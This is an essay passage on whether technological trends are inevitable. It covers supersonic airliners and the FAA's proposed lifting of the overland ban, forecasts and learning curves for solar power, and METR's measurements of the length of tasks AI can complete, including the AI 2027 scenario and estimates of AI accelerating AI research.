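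The Soviet Union offers a partial test, since it had long overland routes and no protesters who could stop an airliner. The Congressional Research Service's *Potential Military Roles for Supersonic Transports* reports that the Soviet supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, was in commercial service for only three years. This suggests that freedom to make noise was not enough for a supersonic airliner to succeed. But the Tu-144 was unreliable, so its record doesn't show how a reliable aircraft would have done.

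Travellers' preference for cheap seats seems to be the strongest explanation. In the 1960s, Boeing expected passengers to move to supersonic aircraft, so it put the 747's cockpit above the main deck to let airlines later fit a cargo door in the nose. Instead, the 747 spread the cost of a flight over several hundred people and made long journeys affordable to many who had never flown. Manufacturers kept improving their airliners, but they used the gains to make travel cheaper rather than faster.

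Slower aircraft also had an advantage because each doubling of speed saves half as much time as the last. On a 3,500-mile flight, going from 140 to 280 mph saves twelve and a half hours, going from 280 to 560 saves just over six, and going from 560 to 1,120 saves about three. Passengers still have to get to the airport and wait there, however fast the plane is. If a supersonic ticket costs $1,000 more and saves three and a half hours, the passenger is paying nearly $300 for each hour saved. Some people will gladly pay that, but too few to fill the world's airliners.

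Economics alone would therefore probably have kept supersonic travel a luxury, but it is much less certain that economics would have ended it. If supersonic routes across America had been legal and a few hundred aircraft had gone into production, a small fleet might well have survived, as first-class cabins have.

In 1965 the American, British, French and Soviet governments and the leading airlines all expected supersonic airliners to come. A determinist can say that supersonic flight never offered a decisive advantage, and so was never on technology's path. It was certainly easy to refuse when ordinary jets served the same routes. But if a determinist can identify a decisive advantage only after customers have chosen, determinism can't predict what they will choose. The advantage also depended on what passengers wanted, since a faster aeroplane with expensive seats succeeds only if enough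 of them care more about time than about the fare.

### Lifting the ban

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban. The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) gives the order's deadline as 3 December 2025, but the agency did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. The House had passed a bill to the same effect in March, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026) described the bill as awaiting action in the Senate.

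The FAA proposes to replace the speed limit with a noise limit. An operator could fly at any speed if it could show that the boom's pressure on the ground would not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's was about 2. Pilots can meet the limit with a technique called Mach cutoff, which relies on the fact that sound travels faster in warm air than in cold. As a boom descends into warmer air it bends upwards, and if the aircraft is not flying too fast, the boom turns back before it reaches the ground. In still air the highest safe speed is roughly:

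cutoff Mach number = speed of sound at the ground ÷ speed of sound at cruising altitude

On a mild day this is about 760 mph divided by 660 mph, or Mach 1.15. An airliner flying that fast would save a little over an hour between New York and Los Angeles. Wind and temperature change the figure, so the crew would need good weather data along the whole route.

The proposal doesn't yet allow an airliner into service. The FAA still has to set noise limits for take-off and landing, and the president's order requires final standards by June 2027. The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) reported that environmental and anti-noise groups were already signalling their opposition in July.

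NASA's experimental X-59 is designed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. Its very long nose spreads out the shock waves so that they don't merge, and the designers hope people will hear only a soft thump. The X-59 first flew on 28 October 2025, as FlightGlobal reported, and first exceeded the speed of sound on 5 June 2026. It reached Mach 1.53 in September, according to El Cronista's *NASA’s experimental X-59 aircraft has flown faster than the speed of sound* (2026). NASA still has to measure the sound on the ground, and then plans to fly over towns and ask residents what they think. Under the FAA's proposal, even a soft boom would remain illegal over land if it exceeded the limit.

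The American company Boom Supersonic wants to sell an airliner called Overture that would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, at fares comparable to today's business class. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) reports 130 orders and pre-orders. Boom's small test aircraft flew faster than sound in early 2025 without an audible boom on the ground, and on 21 November 2026 the company briefly ran the core of its own engine for the first time. EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) reports that the head of United Airlines, one of Boom's customers, said in October 2026 that Overture would not be ready in 2029.

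### Delayed destiny or second choice

The revival can look inevitable, but it has depended on political decisions as well as technical progress. Better weather models and avionics make quiet supersonic flight more practical than it was in 1973. Yet the FAA said even then that it might one day be possible to fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and the rule stayed in force for half a century. It is now being revised because a president ordered the change, largely to give the United States the lead in supersonic flight. Nixon also appealed to technological leadership in 1971, but Congress turned him down.

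So far, the revival is better described as a second choice, made mainly by a government. Businesses are more hesitant. Rolls-Royce withdrew from Boom's engine project in 2022, and three other large engine makers declined to take part. Boom plans to help pay for Overture by first selling its engine core inside gas turbines that power AI data centres, but the launch customer for the turbines cancelled a $1.25 billion deal in September 2026.

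If Overture reaches the market, its sales will be better evidence than Concorde's about whether law or price kept passengers below the speed of sound. They still won't fully separate the two causes, because under the proposed rule Overture could usually fly over land at only about two thirds of its full speed.

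## Solar power and the forecasts that fell short

Extending the trend in airliner speeds produced forecasts that were too high, whereas experts on solar power mostly predicted too little growth. For years they would have come closer by simply extending the trend. But governments paid for much of this growth, so solar power is also a good test of whether a trend can be reliable enough for forecasters and still be the result of people's choices.

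### What the agency projected

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which industrial countries set up after the 1973 oil crisis, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. The table compares some of its projections for solar panels with what people installed. The German broadcaster DW and pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition* report the 2010 projections, pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports the 2018 one, and researchers at LUT University in Finland report the 2022 one in pv magazine. The figure for 2025 is from the think tank Ember and appears in TaiyangNews' *Ember*. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, although panels reach full power only in strong sunshine.

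| Edition | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 85 GW in total by 2017 | About 400 GW |
| 2010 | 180 GW in total by 2024 | The world reached 180 GW in January 2015 and had about 2,000 GW by the end of 2024 |
| 2018 | Yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 647 GW added in 2025 |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | Yearly additions peaking at 657 GW in 2040 | 593 GW added in 2024 and 647 GW in 2025 |

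The last row is the most striking because the net-zero scenario was the agency's most ambitious. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes the pattern behind the other rows. Each edition started from the latest, higher level of yearly installations and kept it roughly constant, although previous editions had done the same and been wrong.

Extending the trend would have given a much more accurate forecast. The world had about 1.3 GW of solar panels at the end of 2000 and about 23 GW at the end of 2009, which is growth of 38 per cent a year. Eight more years of growth at that rate would have brought the total to about 300 GW in 2017. That is a quarter too low, whereas the IEA's figure was almost four fifths too low.

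Extrapolation could also overestimate growth. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5 per cent a year for three decades, and calculated that at this pace it would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy by 2027. They warned that this was only an extrapolation. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), solar generation rose from 256 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 2,778 in 2025, or about 27 per cent a year. At 42.5 per cent a year, it would have reached about 8,800 terawatt-hours. Solar power supplied just under 9 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025, and a much smaller share of all energy. But its share of electricity was already more than half the 16 per cent that the IEA's high-renewables scenario of the time had projected for solar panels in 2050.

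### Scenarios and forecasts

The IEA responds, in its questions and answers on the *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020), that none of its scenarios has ever been a forecast. One scenario includes only policies already in force. The one that critics usually quote, first called New Policies and later Stated Policies, adds plans that governments have announced. Others start from a climate target and work backwards. pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* reports that in 2015 the agency's director, Fatih Birol, said its projections for hydropower and wind had been "on the dot", and that its solar projections were based on the government support in place at the time.

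This is a fair defence of any single edition. If governments have set targets for the next few years and announced nothing further, a scenario that includes only announced plans will show growth levelling off. But governments kept raising their targets as panels became cheaper, and after several editions a reader could reasonably expect the targets to rise again. Birol's claim about wind also doesn't hold for the older editions. By the Energy Watch Group's count, wind capacity in 2010 exceeded the agency's 2002 projection by 260 per cent and its 2004 projection by 104 per cent.

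The agency's market reports, which it does call forecasts, have also been too low. Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021) found that the agency's forecast of renewable additions for 2021 had risen by nearly 40 per cent in a year. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision* describes a bigger revision in 2022.

Caution about policy does not explain the errors in projected costs either. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how quickly the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year, and none was as high as 6 per cent. The actual fall was 15 per cent a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but it actually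 cost about $20. Way and colleagues also found that even projections which assumed strong climate policies and rapid innovation overestimated costs. Many modellers had assumed that costs could never fall below a set minimum, and actual costs repeatedly did.

The IEA wasn't the only forecaster to underestimate solar power. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected the world to install between 124 and 157 GW in 2021, and later raised the range to between 160 and 209 GW. Experts were too optimistic about nuclear power, though. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

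### The learning curve

The trend in cost has a possible explanation that the trend in airliner speeds lacked. In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a rule for the cost of making aeroplanes, which people now call a learning curve, an experience curve or Wright's law:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^−b

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, and cumulative output is everything manufacturers have made so far. Each time this total doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2^−b. If the cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, 2^−b is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. A panel that starts at $100 then costs $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and about $11 after ten, when cumulative output is 1,024 times what it was at the start.

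The formula does not include time, so how fast the cost falls each year depends on how fast output grows. If output doubles every two years, the ten doublings take 20 years and the cost falls by about 11 per cent a year. If output doubles every five years, they take 50 years and the cost falls by about 4 per cent a year.

Doublings also become harder to achieve. The LUT researchers' own plan for an entirely renewable energy system needs 63,400 GW of solar panels, only five doublings from the 2,000 GW of 2024. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, five would reduce it to about a third. Panels have already become cheaper by a much larger factor. Farmer and Lafond put the price of a watt of solar capacity at $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and at 82 cents in 2013.

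### How well such rules predict

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six rules for predicting costs on 62 technologies, from transistors and industrial chemicals to beer. The researchers fitted each rule only to data from before a given year, then checked its forecasts against what happened next. Besides Wright's law, the rules included a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, and a rule in which cost depends on annual production. The others were variants and combinations of these.

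Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law came close. A rule that combined both laws fitted past data well but predicted so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up test, also found Wright's law only slightly ahead and showed that the two laws usually err in the same direction.

Nagy and colleagues found that the result was so close because cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. When cumulative output doubles at regular intervals, a fixed fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed fall per year, so both rules predict the same costs. But the rules have different implications for the dispute between determinists and their opponents. Under Moore's rule progress is "inexorable", as Nagy and colleagues put it, because it depends only on time, whereas under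 Wright's rule it would stop if production stopped. To find out which rule is right, researchers need technologies whose output suddenly sped up or slowed down, and the database had too few.

Farmer and Lafond asked how far ahead such forecasts can be trusted. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend, meaning that it moves by the same average amount each year plus a random shock, and that the shocks add up. If a forecaster looks *τ* years ahead with *m* years of past changes to learn from, the average squared error grows roughly in proportion to:

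τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the shocks. The second comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, an error that grows with each year of the forecast. With five years of data, the two terms add up to 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error (the square root of the sum) is about three times as large for the longer forecast. With the 33 years of data available for solar panels, it is only about 2.4 times as large.

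They tested this formula on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors grew much as it predicts. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast. They expected the price of solar panels to keep falling by about 10 per cent a year, but gave a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. A forecast with such odds is more useful than a single line on a graph because a planner can see how much to rely on the trend.

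Way and colleagues applied Wright's law, with similar error ranges, to solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the ranges, but the forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate. In these tests, however, they calculated costs from the amounts that people actually installed. The results are good evidence that cost follows output, but they don't show that anyone could have forecast the output.

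### Technologies missing from the tests

These samples may make the method look better than it is. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and output, which rules out a product that failed after three years. Farmer and Lafond left out 13 of their 66 technologies that showed no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. They openly excluded these because they wanted to study technologies that improve. But they judged improvement on each technology's whole record, which a forecaster working halfway through it wouldn't have had.

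They also repeated the test with random halves of their sample and got much the same result. No small group of technologies was therefore responsible for it, but the test doesn't account for technologies that were never in the sample. Way and colleagues write that the vast majority of technologies have had roughly constant costs. Carbon capture, for example, has been in commercial use for about 50 years without getting cheaper. A steady fall in cost is therefore worth extrapolating once it has lasted a while, but few new technologies will ever have one.

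### Who bought the panels

For most of their history, solar panels cost far more than other ways of making electricity, so buyers needed a special reason to choose them. Bell Laboratories in the United States produced the first practical silicon cell in 1954, and four years later the satellite Vanguard I carried solar cells into orbit, where no one could deliver fuel. In the 1970s companies bought panels for offshore platforms and remote telephone relays. After the oil crisis the American government paid for research and bought panels in batches, but it cut the research budget sharply in the 1980s.

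Japan started its own solar research programme in 1974, and its electronics companies found a market for solar cells in pocket calculators. From 1994 the government paid up to half the cost of household systems and reduced the subsidy as prices fell.

Germany's programme was much larger and began partly with a citizens' group in Aachen. In the 1990s the group persuaded the city to ensure that owners of solar panels were paid enough for their electricity to cover their costs. A national law adopted the principle in 2000, guaranteeing owners about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for 20 years. This was several times the market price, and electricity customers paid the difference. The law also lowered the guaranteed price for new installations by 5 per cent each year, so manufacturers had to cut their prices to keep their customers. Like the chip industry's roadmaps, the law set a timetable for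 an expected improvement. In 2009 and 2010 Germans installed nearly half of the world's new panels.

Chinese companies built factories to supply them, with help from local governments and loans from state banks. When European demand weakened, the Chinese government introduced guaranteed prices at home in 2011. *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?*, published by Greenpeace's outlet Unearthed, adds that China and India made ambitious solar plans partly because of deadly air pollution from coal. China now makes more than four fifths of the world's panels and, according to Ember, accounted for over half of the growth in solar capacity in 2025.

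Nobody planned this sequence. German politicians had hoped for a strong solar industry at home, but Chinese competition bankrupted many German manufacturers. In the mid-2000s, the subsidies also pushed demand above the supply of purified silicon, and panels stopped getting cheaper for several years.

### Reliable and chosen

A learning curve plots cost against cumulative output, and people decide how much to produce. The trend in solar costs could therefore be reliable and still depend on people's choices. An engineer could predict fairly well how the next doubling of output would affect the price, while the German parliament helped to decide whether that doubling came in two years or ten.

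Way and colleagues use the formula to compare a future in which the world replaces fossil fuels by about 2050 with one in which it mostly keeps them. Solar power gets cheaper sooner in the first future because people build more of it. They estimate about an 80 per cent chance that this future would cost less overall, even without counting climate damage. Such a forecast helps people choose between the two, whereas one based only on the date would give them a reason to wait.

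Falling costs may have caused the growth in output, rather than the reverse. If panels became cheaper for some other reason, such as research or better machinery from the chip industry, people would buy more of them, and the graph would look the same. Way and colleagues accept that output doesn't lower costs directly but stands in for things like effort and research. However, subsidies led Japanese and German households to buy panels in large numbers when solar electricity was still much too expensive to compete. In those years at least, low prices can't explain most of the demand.

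People also couldn't choose how much each doubling of production would cut the cost of solar panels. Governments supported nuclear power generously too, and its costs still rose. Cheap solar power required money and political will, but these worked only because a panel is a small, standard product that factories can make by the million and keep improving.

### Whether the outcome was certain

A determinist can answer that once costs began to fall, the rest was bound to follow. Lower prices opened new markets, and sales in those markets paid for further price falls. If Germany had refused, another country would eventually have found it worthwhile. Ember similarly writes of the "inevitable decline" of fossil generation. The best recent evidence for this view is Pakistan, where families and factories have bought huge numbers of Chinese panels to escape expensive grid electricity, without any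 large national subsidy. The LUT researchers call this a "Solar Blitz".

This seems largely right about the present. Solar power is now so cheap in sunny countries that no single government could stop its spread. But governments can still change the pace. China stopped guaranteeing prices for new solar projects in June 2025. Developers connected about 93 GW in May to beat the deadline, and about 14 GW in June. The IEA's *Renewable capacity additions will continue increasing through 2030, led by solar PV* attributes the faster growth in the Middle East and North Africa mostly to policy incentives that take advantage of solar's low price.

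The argument is much weaker for the year 2000, although costs had been falling for decades by then. Cumulative capacity has doubled about eleven times since. If calculators, satellites and remote telephones had remained the main uses, it might have doubled only every five years, or five times by 2025. With costs falling 20 per cent per doubling, panels would now cost nearly four times as much as they do, and would not reach today's price until about 2055. A determinist could call that a delay, but it would have mattered because power stations would have burned coal and gas for those thirty years.

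## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can do

The best-known trend in AI depends only on the date, unlike a learning curve for solar panels, which depends on how many panels people build. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, published the trend in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR found that the length of the tasks AI models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and calculated that if this continued, AI could within five years do many software tasks that take a person a month.

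Forecasters soon adopted the graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### What the time horizon measures

METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years' experience on average. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours, the square root of one times four. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

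METR then gives an AI model six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. This one slopes downwards, because models fail more often at longer tasks:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the chance is 0.8.

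On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes. The curve through those two points implies that it has an 89 per cent chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26 per cent chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI works by itself. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, so the chance of success on a given task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

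### From three minutes to a working week

The horizons in the table come from Time Horizon 1.1, the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. The last row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays The Decoder's account of METR's result.

| Model | Date of release | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
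| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 (METR's figure is from May) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

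In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The January rows predate it.

METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable, because only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. Even for the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. The interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. That range spans 2.7 doublings, as much progress as AI had made in the previous year or so.

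On 20 November 2026 METR released a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

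The individual horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human task times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error that makes all tasks look twice as long moves the whole trend line up without making it steeper.

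Changing the tasks can make the trend steeper. METR's January revision raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55 per cent and lowered GPT-4's by at least a third, which cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new set of tasks is better, but it had no strict rule for choosing them and admits that this affects the trend.

### One extrapolation and three dates

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours after METR's correction. To find when the trend reaches a working month of 167 hours, a forecaster first counts the doublings:

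log₂(167 / 12) = 3.8

The date then depends on the doubling time. METR's January figures include three doubling times, each from a fit with a different starting point. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings.

| Start of the data | Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
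| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |

The choice of starting year for the trend moves the predicted date when AI can do month-long tasks by 13 months, and the date for year-long tasks by more than two years. A longer record includes more models, but the early ones could do only tasks lasting seconds, and companies have since changed how they train models. A shorter record is more relevant if those changes will last, but a few unusual models can skew the trend.

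GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, provides a rough test of these trends. The slowest trend would have reached a 40-hour week in January 2027, the middle one in September 2026 and the fastest in July 2026. Astra's release date matches the middle trend, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and "about a working week" is not a precise figure.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, makes the same kind of projection from the 2019 and 2023 starting points. It follows METR's rule of leaving out models with time horizons above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable estimates but also removes the models that would show most clearly whether the trend has recently changed. The paper describes its dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast that AI will replace software products.

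### *AI 2027* and the case for a faster curve

The most influential use of the trend is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors. In it, an AI company automates programming and then research in 2027, and superhuman systems follow within months. One of its graphs begins with a doubling time of about four months and makes each doubling about 15 per cent shorter than the last. The doublings then take 4 months, 3.4 months, 2.9 months and so on, which add up to:

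4 / 0.15 = 27 months

After 27 months the horizon becomes infinite, as population did in von Foerster's equation. If each doubling were only 10 per cent shorter than the one before, the horizon would take 40 months to become infinite. So a difference too small to detect in a few years of data moves the date by more than a year.

The length of tasks that AI can do may double more quickly over time, because each doubling may require fewer new skills. Someone who can run a six-month project, for example, can probably run a year-long one. But long projects could also require judgement that shorter ones don't test. Gregory Lewis describes the underlying difficulty in *General capability* (2026): no scale of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer's scale does. METR's graph shows exponential growth in the time humans need for the tasks AI can do, which doesn't settle whether AI capability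 is also growing exponentially.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one. Later that year the scenario *AI 2027* seemed to be failing. On the forum LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, and another user pointed out that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. No model had a horizon that long by then. When the scenario's writers graded their predictions for 2025, they estimated that measured progress had been about two thirds as fast as they had described.

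Yet Mythos Preview reached an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, and has now moved it earlier again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as writing that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all".

People who distrusted such trends have often made worse forecasts. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 9 per cent on average. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, put it at about 2 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. As with solar power, experts were too cautious about a measured trend. But the Olympiad is another test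 with answers that a judge can check, so the result is weak evidence about the kinds of work now in dispute.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR chose tasks that a computer could score, with clear instructions and no need to know a company's history. A new employee or a freelance contractor is therefore a better comparison than someone who knows the project. An experienced employee might finish a two-hour METR task much faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can replace two hours of that person's work.

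METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential growth beyond METR's own tasks, in areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, from very different starting levels. But most of those tests also had answers that a machine could check. Companies can train a model on such tasks by rewarding it automatically for every success, a method called reinforcement learning. It's much harder to reward a good choice of research topic when nobody will know for a year whether it was good.

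The November update included some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own office and none met the standard it expects of an employee, even though the two named in the title led Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

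Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, uses the AI companies' own records in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate the 80 per cent horizon on real work. After allowing for faulty tools and impossible requests, he puts it at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 to 41 times higher, and the original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times higher. A hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, so it would delay the forecast by only two or three years if performance on real work improved as fast as performance on the benchmark. Naam's more important claim is that it doesn't, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on real work grew much more slowly than the benchmark horizon between June and October.

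OpenAI's figures suggest a more complicated trend. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's formula can convert these success rates into time horizons if all the tasks in each group are treated as having the group's midpoint length on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

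| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80 per cent horizon barely changed. The agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80 per cent figures are less certain because they are extrapolated from two points to much shorter tasks. OpenAI's staff also chose the agents' tasks and may have picked harder ones as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

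Which horizon matters depends on how serious a failure would be. A researcher who can check an answer in a minute may accept one success in two, but a hospital or a bank won't. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord offers a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its 80 per cent horizon is then about a third of its 50 per cent horizon, and its 99 per cent horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 40-hour horizon at 50 per cent would therefore have a horizon of only about 35 minutes at 99 per cent.

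### What companies spend to stay on the line

METR's graph, like Ceruzzi's curve of chip density, doesn't show what the progress costs. Epoch's *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) estimated that the cost of training a leading model had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, if a leading model costs $1 billion to train, one built five years later would cost about $80 billion. Companies can pay that much only if their revenue or investors' confidence also grows.

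Ord expects progress to slow because part of the recent gain came from expanding reinforcement learning while it was cheap to do so. Until 2024, companies spent little of their computing power on it. If reinforcement learning takes 1 per cent of the total, doing ten times as much adds 9 per cent to the bill. Once it takes half, doing ten times as much makes the bill five and a half times as large. This is a good reason to distrust the doubling time fitted since 2024, which covers the years when reinforcement learning was growing from almost nothing. By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures. New methods or much higher spending could delay it further, but neither would happen automatically.

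### *AI as Normal Technology*

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that forecasters are tracking the wrong variable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they explicitly reject technological determinism and compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They distinguish improvements in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the time people and institutions need to adopt those products and reorganise around them.

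Factory owners who first bought electric motors often put one large motor where the steam engine had been, and gained little. Productivity rose only when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Where mistakes are dangerous, institutions slow the adoption of technology further, with good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a program that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two thirds of cases.

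They also address the objection that people have adopted AI very quickly. About 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it for somewhere between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Redesigning a job takes much longer than buying a subscription.

Productivity studies give this view some support. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, programmers from the first trial were about 18 per cent faster with AI, but the range of uncertainty included no gain. By then, many programmers were also keeping tasks out of the study if they didn't want to do them without AI, so the later result probably understates the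 benefit. Even so, these programmers had not become several times more productive while METR's horizon doubled repeatedly.

The most enthusiastic users look very different. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September. Its researchers said they would give up a median of 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep their coding agents for three months. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that daily agent activity per researcher had risen from half a working day to 5.7 working days.

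OpenAI's researchers adopted these tools within months, much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's examples from factories and hospitals would suggest. But their employer pays for the tools, they understand them unusually well, and they don't need a regulator's permission to use them. Their experience is therefore a poor guide to how fast a court or a school will change. The "normal technology" view still seems sound for most of the economy, but much less so for AI research, where an intelligence explosion would begin and where few of the institutions that delay other uses of AI have any say.

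### Is AI speeding up AI research?

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup factor of just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

METR staff had unusual access to Anthropic, where they worked from 12 August to 29 October, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the rate could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the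 earlier one, and that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, also with much uncertainty.

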